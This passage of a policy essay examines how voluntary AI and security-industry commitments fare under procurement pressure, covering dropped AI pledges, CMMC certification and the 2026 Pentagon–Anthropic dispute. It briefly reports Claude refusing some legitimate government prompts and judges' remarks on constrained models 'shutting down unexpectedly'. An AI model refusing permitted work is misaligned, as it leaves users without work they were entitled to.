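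Google removed the pledge on weapons and surveillance in February 2025. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president, defended the new principles in a company blog post. They cited a global competition for leadership in AI and argued that democracies should lead its development, with companies and governments that share their values working together on goals including national security. The new principles still commit Google to respecting international law and human rights. Five months later, Google had one of the Pentagon's contracts worth up to $200 million. The contract doesn't prove that Google dropped the pledge to win it, because the pledge never covered all military work and might have allowed much of what the contract involves.

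OpenAI's usage policy once explicitly banned weapons development and "military and warfare" uses. In January 2024, the company removed the general military ban, as The Intercept reported, but still prohibited users from developing weapons or harming people. OpenAI said it wanted principles that were easier to remember and apply, and that some national security work fitted its mission. It cited a project with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to help secure widely used software. The old wording might have forbidden that work.

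The complaint about the old rule is fair, because a ban on all military use would stop a developer from helping an army hospital with its records. But a company that wanted to allow only cybersecurity and medicine could have listed them as exceptions. OpenAI dropped the general ban instead, and within eighteen months it too had a Pentagon contract.

Anthropic's promise concerned the development of dangerous models and is separate from its limits on military use. In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, the company committed to pause training or delay the release of more powerful models if its safety measures could not keep up with them. In February 2026, it dropped the unilateral commitment to pause. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that Anthropic would not help anyone by stopping training, and that one-sided commitments made little sense while competitors were racing ahead.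 In the revised policy, Anthropic argues that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful would set the pace.

Kaplan may be right. If a pause by one company merely hands the lead to a worse one, the pause could do harm, and the company would be right to give it up. But the same was true in 2023, when Anthropic already had competitors. A promise to stop is valuable mainly when stopping would set the company back and others continue, so a company that withdraws the promise for that reason gives up most of what made it valuable.

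Google and Anthropic both justified their changes by pointing to rivals. This is an argument for a shared code, because a company loses less by refusing work that its competitors must also refuse. But the code only helps if the competitors stay in it. If any company can leave, the first to resign gets all the business that the others turn down, and it earns more when the remaining members follow the code strictly.

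A company that abandons a private promise may face bad press, lose employees who joined because of the promise, or find that customers are less likely to believe its next one. Google faced real consequences from its own staff in 2018. But nobody outside these companies had the power to delay the changes, demand evidence for the reasons or impose a penalty.

### Scoring the 2023 commitments

In July 2023 seven AI companies, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, made voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more, including Palantir, followed in September, and Apple joined in 2024. Among other things, the companies promised to test models before release, protect model weights from theft, help people recognise AI-generated content and publish what their systems could and could not do. These commitments, which preceded the White House pact of September 2026, had no inspectors and no procedure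 for removing a company.

Wang, Huang and colleagues tried to measure compliance in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). They turned the eight commitments into a scoring rubric and looked for public evidence that each of the 16 companies had done what it promised. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and the average was a little above half. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17 percent and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

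A zero here means that the researchers found no qualifying public evidence. A company may guard its weights well but say little about how, because the details could help a thief. The scores therefore measure disclosure better than conduct, which favors companies that publish more. Wang, Huang and colleagues conclude that companies should have to make verifiable disclosures about how they keep such commitments.

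A high score wouldn't show that signing had constrained a company either, since several of the companies were already testing their models before July 2023. As with the security companies, a researcher would have to compare each company's practices before and after it signed.

Later scorings have mostly used other criteria. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, asks a panel of experts to grade leading developers on their safety practices in general. The best overall grade in its December 2025 edition was a C+, which went to Anthropic and OpenAI, and no company got better than a D for its plans to control AI far more capable than today's. Poor grades may embarrass a company, and they give journalists and employees something to cite, but they carry no other penalty. Five months later, the Pentagon admitted OpenAI to its classified networks and left out Anthropic,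 which had the same overall grade, for reasons unrelated to either company's score.

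## When buyers require the certificate

The United States made the private security standards binding by writing them into its contracts, but it required certificates less than people often think.

### Complying without a certificate

Section 833 of the US defense authorization act for 2011 called for standards for private security contractors and for certification against them. The Pentagon then wrote the standards into a contract clause, 252.225-7039. The current text, *Defense Contractors Performing Private Security Functions Outside the United States* (2023), requires a contractor to comply with PSC.1 or ISO 18788.

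The clause applies abroad, in areas of combat, peace operations and other designated military operations. It covers guarding and any other job for which the contract requires people to carry weapons. The company must report every incident in which its guards fire a weapon, come under attack, or kill or injure someone. It must also give government investigators access to its staff. If the company breaks the rules, the Pentagon can make it replace guards at the company's expense and can withhold or recover bonus payments. The breach is also recorded in the databases that officials consult before awarding contracts. These penalties cost a company more than anything the Association can impose.

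However, the clause does not require a certificate. When the Pentagon revised it, someone proposed requiring contractors to produce one from a nationally accredited certification body. The Pentagon replied, in the Federal Register's *Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement* (2016), that it had no statutory authority to demand this. Section 833 only allowed it to consider certification "as a factor in the evaluation of proposals". A certificate could therefore help a bidder win, but the Pentagon could not reject a bidder for lacking one.

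Suppose two companies bid to guard a supply depot. One has paid for an audit and holds a certificate, so an auditor has at least looked at its procedures. The other has written similar procedures and promises to follow them, but no auditor has ever visited. Both can satisfy the clause. If the second company's vetting files are empty, it has broken its contract, but only an official who asks to see the files will find out.

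The duty to comply is stronger in another way, because it lasts as long as the contract and covers all guarding done under it in those areas, whereas a certificate may cover only some sites. A careful buyer would therefore want both the duty and the certificate.

The Pentagon awarded 159 contracts for guard services abroad in fiscal year 2013 and 123 the next year, some of them outside the designated areas. With so few contracts, officials could in principle have checked compliance themselves. Under the clause, a contractor keeps all its duties even if the government fails to provide oversight.

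### The State Department's letter

The State Department went further. Its Worldwide Protective Services programme hires armed bodyguards, embassy guards and emergency teams to protect American diplomats. Blackwater was working for the department at Nisour Square, so the department knew how much a contractor's misconduct could harm it.

In 2013, shortly before the Association's launch, the State Department said it "anticipates" making membership a requirement for bidders on the next contract. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *State Department to Incorporate International Code of Conduct* reproduces the statement, which made the requirement conditional on the Association first attracting "significant industry participation". A buyer that accepts only members needs enough members to compete for the work, but companies have little reason to join until a buyer asks them to. By announcing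 its intention early, the department gave companies a reason to join before membership was required.

ICoCA publishes an account of what followed, prepared by Anyssa Boyer of Geneva's Graduate Institute. Bidders must supply a letter from the Association confirming that they are members in good standing. The 2020 tender for the current contract, which runs from December 2021 to 2031, extended this requirement to every company in a bidding team and to subcontractors that provide security services. Team members also had to comply with PSC.1. On paper, this closes the gap that lets uncertified subcontractors work for the Association's members.

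The account's headline says that the department made certification mandatory, but the letter confirms only membership. The letter could also come from a transitional member, a company that had joined the Association but not yet obtained its certificate.

The account also overstates the effect. It says that four early contractors, including DynCorp and Torres, did not win renewed contracts because they were neither certified nor affiliated. But it offers no evidence that this decided the awards, and companies could not become affiliates until 2020, four years after the second round of contracts began.

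Other parts of the account contradict each other. It says GardaWorld, Aegis, SOC and Triple Canopy had been members for more than five years, with certification under way in 2017 or 2018. It also says the listed companies were not members when they won the second contract or when the third began in 2021, and that they probably joined to meet their obligations. Boyer may have confused membership with certification. Acuity and Sallyport, two other contractors, obtained the Association's certificate only in 2022, but they could have been transitional members before that. Or the department may have let winners join after the award, which would mean it did not enforce its bidding rule. The letters that bidders submitted would show which explanation is right.

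Even if the companies joined only after winning the contract, this suggests that a buyer can make companies join. They would have done so because the contract required it, and they took on dues, reporting duties and eventually audits. This is constraint in a narrow sense, since they might otherwise have avoided these obligations. The PSC.1 certificate held by GardaWorld's federal subsidiary covers only its work for Worldwide Protective Services, so the subsidiary seems to have bought little more than this customer needed.

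None of this shows that guards behaved better. The department also supervised them far more closely than the Association could. The department's special agents oversee the contractors, and guards must complete 164 hours of approved training before they deploy. If shootings became rarer under the programme, this supervision would more likely be the cause than certification by the Association. A researcher could use the department's incident reports to help separate the two effects by comparing companies that joined the Association at different times while working under the same supervisors.

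### Other clients

The Pentagon told the Association's General Assembly in 2014 that it would treat membership as a sign of compliance when it chose contractors. Britain endorsed PSC.1 in 2012. Switzerland used legislation as well as purchasing. Its Federal Act on Private Security Services Provided Abroad, in force since 2015, requires companies that provide such services from Switzerland to accede to the Code. The United Nations' 2012 guidelines on armed security companies made participation in the Code a condition of selection. The mining company Barrick uses a certified company at North Mara, though that doesn't show that it requires the certificate.

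ICoCA's procurement guide, *Private Security Services* (2021), includes a clause that clients can copy into tenders. The clause requires bidders to be "a Member or an Affiliate in good standing" and to confirm that they comply with the Code. A client that uses it may therefore hire an affiliate, which never has to become certified.

The guide has a good reason for asking less, because many regions have few or no certified companies and a strict requirement would leave a client there with hardly anyone to hire. It suggests that such a client hire an uncertified company and write progress towards membership and certification into the contract. The company then has a financial reason to improve, provided the client checks on its progress and is willing to replace it.

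Clients can also strengthen the Association's monitoring. The guide advises them to invite the Association to inspect the security work they pay for. A client that agreed to these inspections in the contract would give up its power to block a site visit, at little expense.

But the guide also tells clients that hiring the Association's companies places "much of the human rights due diligence on ICoCA". A client might read this and stop checking the companies itself. The Association's small staff can't replace checks by clients who see the guards every day.

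### A certificate to protect the buyer's data

In 2020, the Pentagon set up a programme to require cybersecurity certificates, four years after saying that it could not require certificates from guard companies. The programme, called the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), covers companies that hold sensitive but unclassified government information. *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office, says the programme is meant to ensure that defense companies comply with cybersecurity requirements.

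Before the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), contract clause 252.204-7012 already required companies to safeguard defense information, and companies vouched for their own compliance. The law firm Faegre Drinker's note *DoD Suspends CMMC Phase II Third-Party Audit Requirements* (2026) describes the old system as "exclusively self-attested" and CMMC as a move towards tiered assessment.

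A company that grades itself has a reason to inflate its score, since a low score could lose it a contract and nobody may check a high one. PreVeil, which sells compliance software, told the Pentagon in 2026 that self-assessment without real consequences had proved ineffective, and cited inflated scores and fraud settlements. Contractors may also misjudge themselves. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Contractors' CMMC Confidence Rises as Ability to Prove It Falls Behind* that two industry surveys found companies' confidence growing while their ability to demonstrate compliance lagged. Cybersecurity vendors released both surveys and benefit if contractors feel unprepared, but companies have an incentive to inflate their scores whether or not the surveys are accurate.

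The programme has three levels:

- Level 1 protects non-public information that the government provides, or that a company produces for it, under a contract. The company assesses itself every year against 15 basic requirements and must meet all of them.
- Level 2 protects "controlled unclassified information", which is not secret but which a law or government policy requires agencies to safeguard. It has 110 requirements. A company may leave some unmet for up to 180 days if it has a plan to fix them.
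- Level 3 adds an assessment by the Pentagon's own cybersecurity assessors.

At Level 2, a company either assesses itself every three years or, where the contract requires it, hires an accredited outside assessor. Companies at both self-assessed levels must also affirm their compliance every year. A company can't win a contract unless it has reached the level the contract specifies. Subcontractors must submit their own results and affirmations (Federal Register, 2025).

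The Pentagon planned to introduce this over three years. Phase I began on 10 November 2025 and relied mainly on self-assessments. Phase II would have introduced outside certification at Level 2 a year later.

### The Pentagon suspends outside certification

On 13 July 2026, four months before the deadline, the Pentagon suspended Phase II. According to Byte Back (2026), a law firm's blog, a second memo issued the same day told officials to delete requirements for outside certification from tenders, and to remove them from existing contracts when they next renewed or amended them. The programme remains in Phase I, and the Department of War says that officials may require only self-assessments. The Pentagon will also carry out some assessments itself.

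Officials gave cost and speed as their main reasons. The Department of War's *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026) says the expense was driving innovative companies out of defense work and would delay new capabilities. Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, added that there were too few assessors to meet the November deadline, according to the department's *War Department Changes Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Requirements* (2026).

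The programme had too few outside assessors. *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates* (Host, 2026) put the number at around 100 and cited experts who thought thousands were needed. PreVeil estimates that an assessment costs $30,000 to $50,000 and that the defense industry has about 80,000 companies. Assessing all of them would cost $2.4 billion to $4 billion. To finish in three years, each of the 100 assessors would have to complete about 270 assessments a year, or more than one every working day. This overstates the load, because many companies need only Level 1, which doesn't require an outside assessment, but even a quarter of that load would be heavy.

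Davies also criticised what the assessments measured. *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform* (Harper, 2026) reports that she told a conference in September that "compliance doesn't equal security". An assessor checks a company's defences at one point in time, while attackers keep changing their methods. She also complained that the programme did not cover protecting production-line machinery. Both objections are fair, but neither explains why self-assessment would be better. A self-assessment is also a check at one point in time, and a company has more reason than an outside assessor to rate its own defences too highly.

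The Pentagon received more than 1,100 responses to its request for comments, and Davies said that over half favoured the pause. Many presumably came from companies that would have had to pay for assessments. The assessors, who were losing business, asked how the Pentagon would now verify that its suppliers followed the rules. Davies conceded that the Pentagon had yet to work that out. Katie Arrington, a former chief information officer at the Pentagon, argued in *CMMC Works. Now let's sharpen it* (2026) that this was the wrong moment to loosen the standard.

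A task force had 60 days to review the programme. By late October it had outlined short- and medium-term steps to address the problems, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026).

Some contractors are still pursuing certification without the deadline. MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* describes a survey by Redspin, an assessment firm, in which most respondents had Level 2 certification or were still working towards it. Their cybersecurity spending had barely changed. This suggests that a requirement can keep some of its effect after the buyer withdraws it. But companies that answer an assessment firm's survey are probably keener on certification than most. They may also expect the deadline to return, or work for larger contractors that still require a certificate.

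### What a false statement costs

Self-assessment under CMMC carries a legal risk that the Association's annual questionnaires do not. The False Claims Act lets the US government sue a company that knowingly makes false statements to get paid, and recover three times its losses plus a penalty for each false claim. An employee who knows about the fraud can sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of the money.

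Robinson, Jefcoat and colleagues (2026), in *What Defense Contractors Should Know About DOD's Suspension of CMMC Phase 2*, warn that self-assessments, submitted scores and yearly affirmations remain sources of liability. The Justice Department has a dedicated initiative for such cases. Byte Back suggests that a company's score could become "Exhibit A" in an investigation. An executive who affirms that the company meets all 110 requirements after its security team has reported that 30 are missing creates evidence against the company.

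The Act punishes only false statements made knowingly or recklessly, so a company that made an honest mistake faces little risk of liability. An outside assessor could catch both mistakes and lies. The Act also depends on someone discovering the falsehood, which usually happens after the data has been at risk for some time. Still, the threat of triple damages for a false signed statement may restrain a company more than an audit by a firm that it chose and can replace.

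A voluntary code has no such penalty of its own. One can apply if a government buyer makes compliance a condition of payment, because a company that lies about following the code may then be lying to get public money. But the company would have to claim compliance to the government, not only to the Association.

### What a military buyer will insist on

CMMC can already apply to AI suppliers if their defense contracts involve the information it protects. It exempts purchases made up solely of off-the-shelf products, so a company that sold only a standard product might be exempt. The security clause covers AI suppliers much less well. A developer's engineers could spend a year at a base in a combat zone helping officers use its targeting software, and the clause would not apply to them as long as they guarded nothing and their contract did not require them to carry weapons.

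A military buyer can make companies meet a standard, and could in principle require AI suppliers to hold a certificate. It may first need authority from the legislature, as the Pentagon said it did for guard companies. But the buyer chooses what the certificate covers. CMMC protects the Pentagon's own data. It doesn't test whether a supplier's model can distinguish a bus from a troop carrier, or limit what the army may do with the answer. A supplier could meet every CMMC requirement while selling software for purposes that any code would forbid.

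The suspension is even more discouraging for hopes that armies will enforce a code. The Pentagon had a direct interest in these checks, since a careless supplier could expose its information to foreign spies. Yet it gave up outside certification when this threatened to slow the supply of weapons and equipment. An army would probably give up more easily on checks that mainly protect foreign civilians.

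Cost would be a weaker excuse with the largest AI suppliers. A $50,000 assessment can drive a small machine shop out of defense work, but Google or Microsoft could easily afford it. Slow assessment would be a stronger excuse, because developers release new models every few months and an assessor who took half a year would certify a product that the army had already replaced.

Armies and civilians share some interests, since both benefit when firms test error rates and keep reliable records. A code could write those duties in language that procurement officers can copy into contracts, much as they copied PSC.1. The officers have no such reason to copy a rule that would stop the army from doing something it wants to do.

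## When the military buyer rejects the supplier's limits

The Pentagon failed to insist on certificates from security companies, but it never objected to their following the Code. In February 2026, however, it demanded that Anthropic drop two limits on how the military could use its Claude models. When the company refused, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared it a risk to national security. The limits came from Anthropic's own usage policy, and no code or association backed them. But a code that restricted how an army may use AI would have to deal with the same buyer.

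### The contract and the two limits

American defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security work, through Anthropic's partners. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued on 27 August by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out the undisputed facts. A Pentagon security agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months and gave it a Top Secret clearance. In July 2025 the company won a two-year contract worth up to $200 million.

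The usage policy for this work was looser than the commercial one, allowing foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. But it always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare", which Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) describes as the use of weapons that fire without human involvement. The Pentagon granted the clearance and the contract while both limits were in force.

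Anthropic could enforce these limits only through its contract. It could not see what soldiers asked Claude Gov. A monitoring tool scored their requests for risk, but it couldn't block them, and Anthropic couldn't see the scores. If the Pentagon had used Claude for mass surveillance of Americans, Anthropic could have invoked the contract only if it had found out.

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's generative AI platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove every limit and accept "all lawful uses" by the department, its contractors and their subcontractors. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth made the demand general policy by ordering officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services.

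Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the limit on autonomous warfare by arguing that Claude could not yet carry it out reliably and that a mistake could be grave. He defended the limit on surveillance by arguing that AI makes possible forms of it that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more about Americans than its users intended. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

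### From ultimatum to designation

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said he had many other vendors who had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, which can shut a supplier out of government contracts, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits. Lin later pointed out that the threats were contradictory because one treated the company as a danger and the other as essential.

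Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and said that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours, according to ABC News' *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026).

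Afterwards, on 2 March, Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Anthropic, wrote a four-page memo explaining why the company was a risk. Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March. On 4 March Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and told him they were "very close". The Pentagon's chief information officer then gave officials 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

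Losing the contract would have cost Anthropic at most $100 million a year. The company estimated that the full set of measures would cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions", at least twenty times as much. That estimate came from a party to the litigation, and the courts blocked some of the measures early. But more than a hundred business customers had contacted Anthropic with doubts about working with it, and one partner switched to a rival's model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration, which has nothing to do with defense.

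By this inquiry's test, Anthropic's policy constrained Anthropic, because the company gave up a sale it could have kept by deleting two clauses. This is clearer evidence of constraint than Google's withdrawal from the JEDI competition, which Google might have lost anyway. The policy did not constrain the Pentagon, which then bought from other suppliers.

### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth had used two statutes, and Congress sends challenges under them to different courts. Anthropic therefore filed two cases on 9 March, one before Lin in San Francisco and one in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. Lin suspended the measures before her on 26 March. The D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation under the other statute. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court said it would not manage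 how the Pentagon obtains "vital AI technology during an active military conflict".

Lin's case concerned 10 U.S.C. § 3252, a procurement law that Congress passed after worrying in 2010 about tampering with military computer systems. The law defines a supply chain risk as the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage a system, "maliciously introduce unwanted function" or otherwise subvert it. Lin ruled that this definition covers covert acts, whereas Anthropic had stated its terms openly. The Pentagon had also skipped required steps. Its rules require the under secretary for intelligence to write the risk assessment, but Michael wrote it. Hegseth told Congress that no milder measure was available, but he did not discuss any.

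She also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it. In his announcement, Hegseth attacked the company's "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric", and Michael's memo listed its hostility "through the press" among the reasons the risk had grown. She found that the government had violated the Fifth Amendment too, by not giving Anthropic notice and a chance to respond before it acted. Lin struck down the designation under this law. She also struck down Hegseth's ban on contractors dealing with Anthropic, which the government conceded had no basis in statute, and blocked the president's government-wide order. She did not make the Pentagon buy Claude, and she noted that it was free to choose its suppliers.

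On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit ruled two to one against Anthropic over its designation under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. That law covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to "deny" its function. Judge Katsas, joined by Judge Rao, held that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to Bot Mutiny's news report *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which quotes the opinion at length. Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and the Pentagon will need new versions.

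The majority also rejected the constitutional claims. It held that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term the Pentagon considered essential, not for the company's views on AI regulation. It also found that the late notice had done no harm, because Anthropic put its case to Hegseth afterwards and he rejected it in June. Judge Henderson dissented. She argued that the verbs around "manipulate" in the statute, such as "sabotage", show that Congress meant deceptive acts, not a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of limits that the government dislikes.

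Both rulings can stand because they use different definitions. The D.C. majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition. In practice, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of contractors' work on them, while civilian agencies can use it, as can contractors for unrelated business. Some contractors may stop using it even for unrelated business. In Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, lawyers at the firm Blank Rome suggest that contractors consider dropping Anthropic's products entirely.

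The rulings are harder to reconcile on motive. Lin thought officials had punished a critic, while the D.C. majority thought they had responded to the refusal of a contract clause. Lin was also judging the public announcements of 27 February, which were much more openly hostile than the formal paperwork, but the courts still disagreed about the same few weeks and the same memo.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The request was still pending in mid-November, and the exclusion remains in force until the court acts. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to grant the request, because in three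 major cases since 2018 it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive.

### The Pentagon's argument

The Pentagon's case, put as premises, runs roughly as follows:

1. Elected leaders and the officials they appoint decide, within the law, how the armed forces fight.
2. A supplier that restricts lawful uses could make a military operation fail.
3. The Pentagon can't inspect a model well enough to rule this out.
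4. It should therefore exclude a supplier that insists on restrictions.

Amodei wrote that the department, "not private companies, makes military decisions", so Anthropic and the Pentagon agree on who decides. They disagree about whether a company takes such a decision away from the government when it declines to supply a tool for one purpose. Usually it doesn't, since an army that can't buy landmines from one factory can buy them from another. But a restriction on a product already in use is more intrusive, because the army may have made plans that depend on the product. Michael testified that Anthropic's leaders said in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to a limit. If that is accurate, the Pentagon was right to reject the arrangement, because a commander under missile attack can't wait for a company's approval.

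The claim that Anthropic could make an operation fail has changed. Michael's memo warned that the company might disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a battle. Anthropic produced evidence that it can't access, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it, and the government stopped pressing the point. The government then argued that Anthropic could secretly tamper with the next version before delivery, but had no evidence that the company had done so or planned to.

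A more modest version of this worry is sound. A model trained to refuse some requests may refuse the wrong ones. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention ran into this in 2025, when the commercial version of Claude declined some of its prompts. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the D.C. majority noted that Claude's restrictions had blocked government users more than once. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Katsas, who wrote of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly".

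But this worry is about training, while the Pentagon's ultimatum was about a contract. If Amodei had signed on 27 February, Claude would still have refused the same prompts the next morning. The government's own lawyers said that Anthropic might alter a model regardless of what the contract allowed. If so, the danger would have existed whether or not Anthropic signed.

The government is right that AI models are hard to inspect, but this is true of every supplier's models. Government lawyers told Lin that AI models are too large and opaque to evaluate like hardware. Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box" at the May hearing, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than rival models. The Pentagon and its cloud providers also test each new version before they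 deploy it.

The remaining argument was about trust. A buyer doesn't need to prove sabotage to stop buying from a company it no longer trusts. That justifies ending the contract, and probably also keeping Claude out of software that contractors build for weapons, but not barring contractors from using Claude for payroll. Notice & Comment, a blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, notes that the department could have wound down the relationship through ordinary procurement.

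Michael distrusted Anthropic partly because one of its executives had asked a contractor about the use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. Media reports identified the contractor as Palantir and the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Anthropic suggested that there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon that he had no objection to the use. Michael still wrote that the episode raised "material doubts" about whether the company would make its software stop working. His reaction matters a great deal for any code, because asking how a client uses a product is about the mildest of the "reasonable steps" against misuse that paragraph 25 of the Code requires.

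### Anthropic's argument

Anthropic's case has a different structure:

1. A company may decline to sell on terms it rejects.
2. Claude is not reliable enough to kill people without human control.
3. The law doesn't yet address what AI makes possible in surveillance, so a promise to stay within the law protects Americans too little.
4. Anthropic may therefore keep its two limits, and the government may respond only by taking its business elsewhere.

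Lin accepted the first premise and most of the conclusion. The D.C. majority left companies free to refuse but made the consequences of refusing much worse. Henderson warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would also have to agree to the secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat under the 2018 law.

The reliability premise is a factual claim about a product, and the developer is well placed to make it. But the Pentagon tests the models too, and it knows more about the weapons and the battlefield. The claim will also stop being true if models improve enough, as Amodei implied when he wrote of what "today's technology" can do. A limit tied to a test would therefore fit this premise better than a flat ban. The parties could have agreed on a maximum error rate and an independent party to measure it.

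If the Pentagon responds to Anthropic's refusal by putting a rival's equally unreliable model in the same drone, the people underneath are no safer. Anthropic has then avoided taking part in the harm, which matters to its staff and perhaps to its customers, but the limit was meant to protect the people underneath. The refusal could still protect them if the replacement arrives late or works better, or if the publicity leads Congress to act.

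The surveillance premise rests on a judgement about what a government should do to its citizens, not on doubts about reliability, since a perfectly accurate model would make mass surveillance worse. The Pentagon can fairly reply that Congress should fill gaps in surveillance law. That reply would settle the matter if Anthropic were trying to prevent the government from using any tool to watch people. But Anthropic was only declining to supply its own model, and had offered to help install another supplier's.

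Still, a right to refuse protects foolish refusals as well as wise ones, so a supplier could use it to stop an army from planning medical evacuations. The right is tolerable because the army can go to a competitor, but that also makes one company's limits easy to get around.

### What the other suppliers accepted

Hegseth's remark about other vendors was accurate. Under the 2025 contracts that Biddle obtained, Google, OpenAI and xAI had accepted "warfighting" work before the dispute began, as had Anthropic itself. Redactions prevent a full comparison of the companies' limits. The later wording is public, and it hardly varies:

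| Date | Where the wording appears | Permitted use |
|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2025 | The Pentagon's demand to Anthropic | "all lawful uses" |
| January 2026 | Hegseth's instruction for all AI contracts | "any lawful use" |
| May 2026 | Announcement of the classified-network deals with eight companies | "lawful operational use" |

None of these phrases names a forbidden use. They leave the limits to the law, which the Pentagon's own lawyers interpret first. The word "operational" might exclude uses such as pure research, but not autonomous weapons. Individual agreements may contain further conditions that the announcement omits. OpenAI's deal in February reportedly included a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in a memo to his staff. He was writing about a rival that had just replaced his company, so his opinion is weak evidence.

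Paragraph 20 of the Code, which bans signing contracts that conflict with it, would rule out few contracts with clauses this vague. To have any effect, a code would instead have to let members sign only contracts that expressly exclude certain uses. Anthropic applied that rule to itself, and the Pentagon would not accept it.

The military's use of AI still grew quickly. *Pentagon boasts of using AI to write reports mandated by Congress* (2026) reports the department's claim that the number of its people using commercial AI tools through GenAI.mil rose from 80,000 in December 2025 to 1.5 million in June 2026. Much of this use is office work, including personnel evaluations and award citations, where one good model can probably replace another.

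The government did not replace Anthropic as fully at the frontier. In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a new model that it offered for defensive cybersecurity, and White House officials discussed working with the company on it. According to news reports cited in Lin's order, the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, was starting to use it. Lin took this as a sign that officials didn't really believe Anthropic was a saboteur. It also suggests that a supplier keeps some bargaining power until a competitor can offer the government the same thing.

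### The Pentagon's own rules

If suppliers accept any lawful use, restraint beyond what the law requires depends on the Pentagon's own policies, which it calls Responsible AI. The department adopted ethical principles in 2020 and in 2022 set out 64 tasks for putting them into practice. The Government Accountability Office's *Artificial Intelligence* reviewed progress in October 2026.

According to the review, the January 2026 strategy changed the meaning of Responsible AI to using models free from usage policies that might limit lawful military applications. A supplier's limit of the kind Anthropic wanted therefore now counts against a model under the department's own definition.

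The checks that remain are thinly staffed. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) summarises findings that 29 of the 64 tasks were still incomplete in April 2026. The council that coordinates the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and it still has no charter. Both that paper and Oliverio's *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) report that the responsible office had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026. Officials thought they were unlikely to fill the rest during a reorganisation.

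GAO also asked ten parts of the military about one AI project each. Nine had set up, or started to set up, oversight bodies in their guidance, and seven had done the same for oversight activities. Officials acknowledged that AI weapons and other projects don't always closely follow the Pentagon's guidelines (Eisner, 2026, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*). The Marine Corps said the Responsible AI tools were not available on classified systems. The Air Force complained that suppliers would not reveal enough about the data and algorithms behind their models.

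These were ten projects out of 378, and GAO cautions against generalising from them. GAO found unfinished tasks, not unlawful strikes, and the Pentagon has accepted both of its recommendations, to give the council a charter and to address the staffing. But the findings weaken the claim that suppliers can safely leave restraint to the customer. The Air Force's complaint does support the Pentagon on one point, because officers can't judge a model that its developer won't explain. A code could require members to provide that information, and the buyer would support that requirement.

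### What a shared code would have changed

If every leading American developer had signed a code containing Anthropic's two limits before February 2026, and all of them had kept to it, the code would have protected each company from being replaced by another. Hegseth couldn't have told Amodei about his many other vendors, and OpenAI couldn't have signed with the Pentagon that evening. Excluding one company would have gained Hegseth nothing, and excluding all of them would have left the Pentagon without the best models in the middle of a war.

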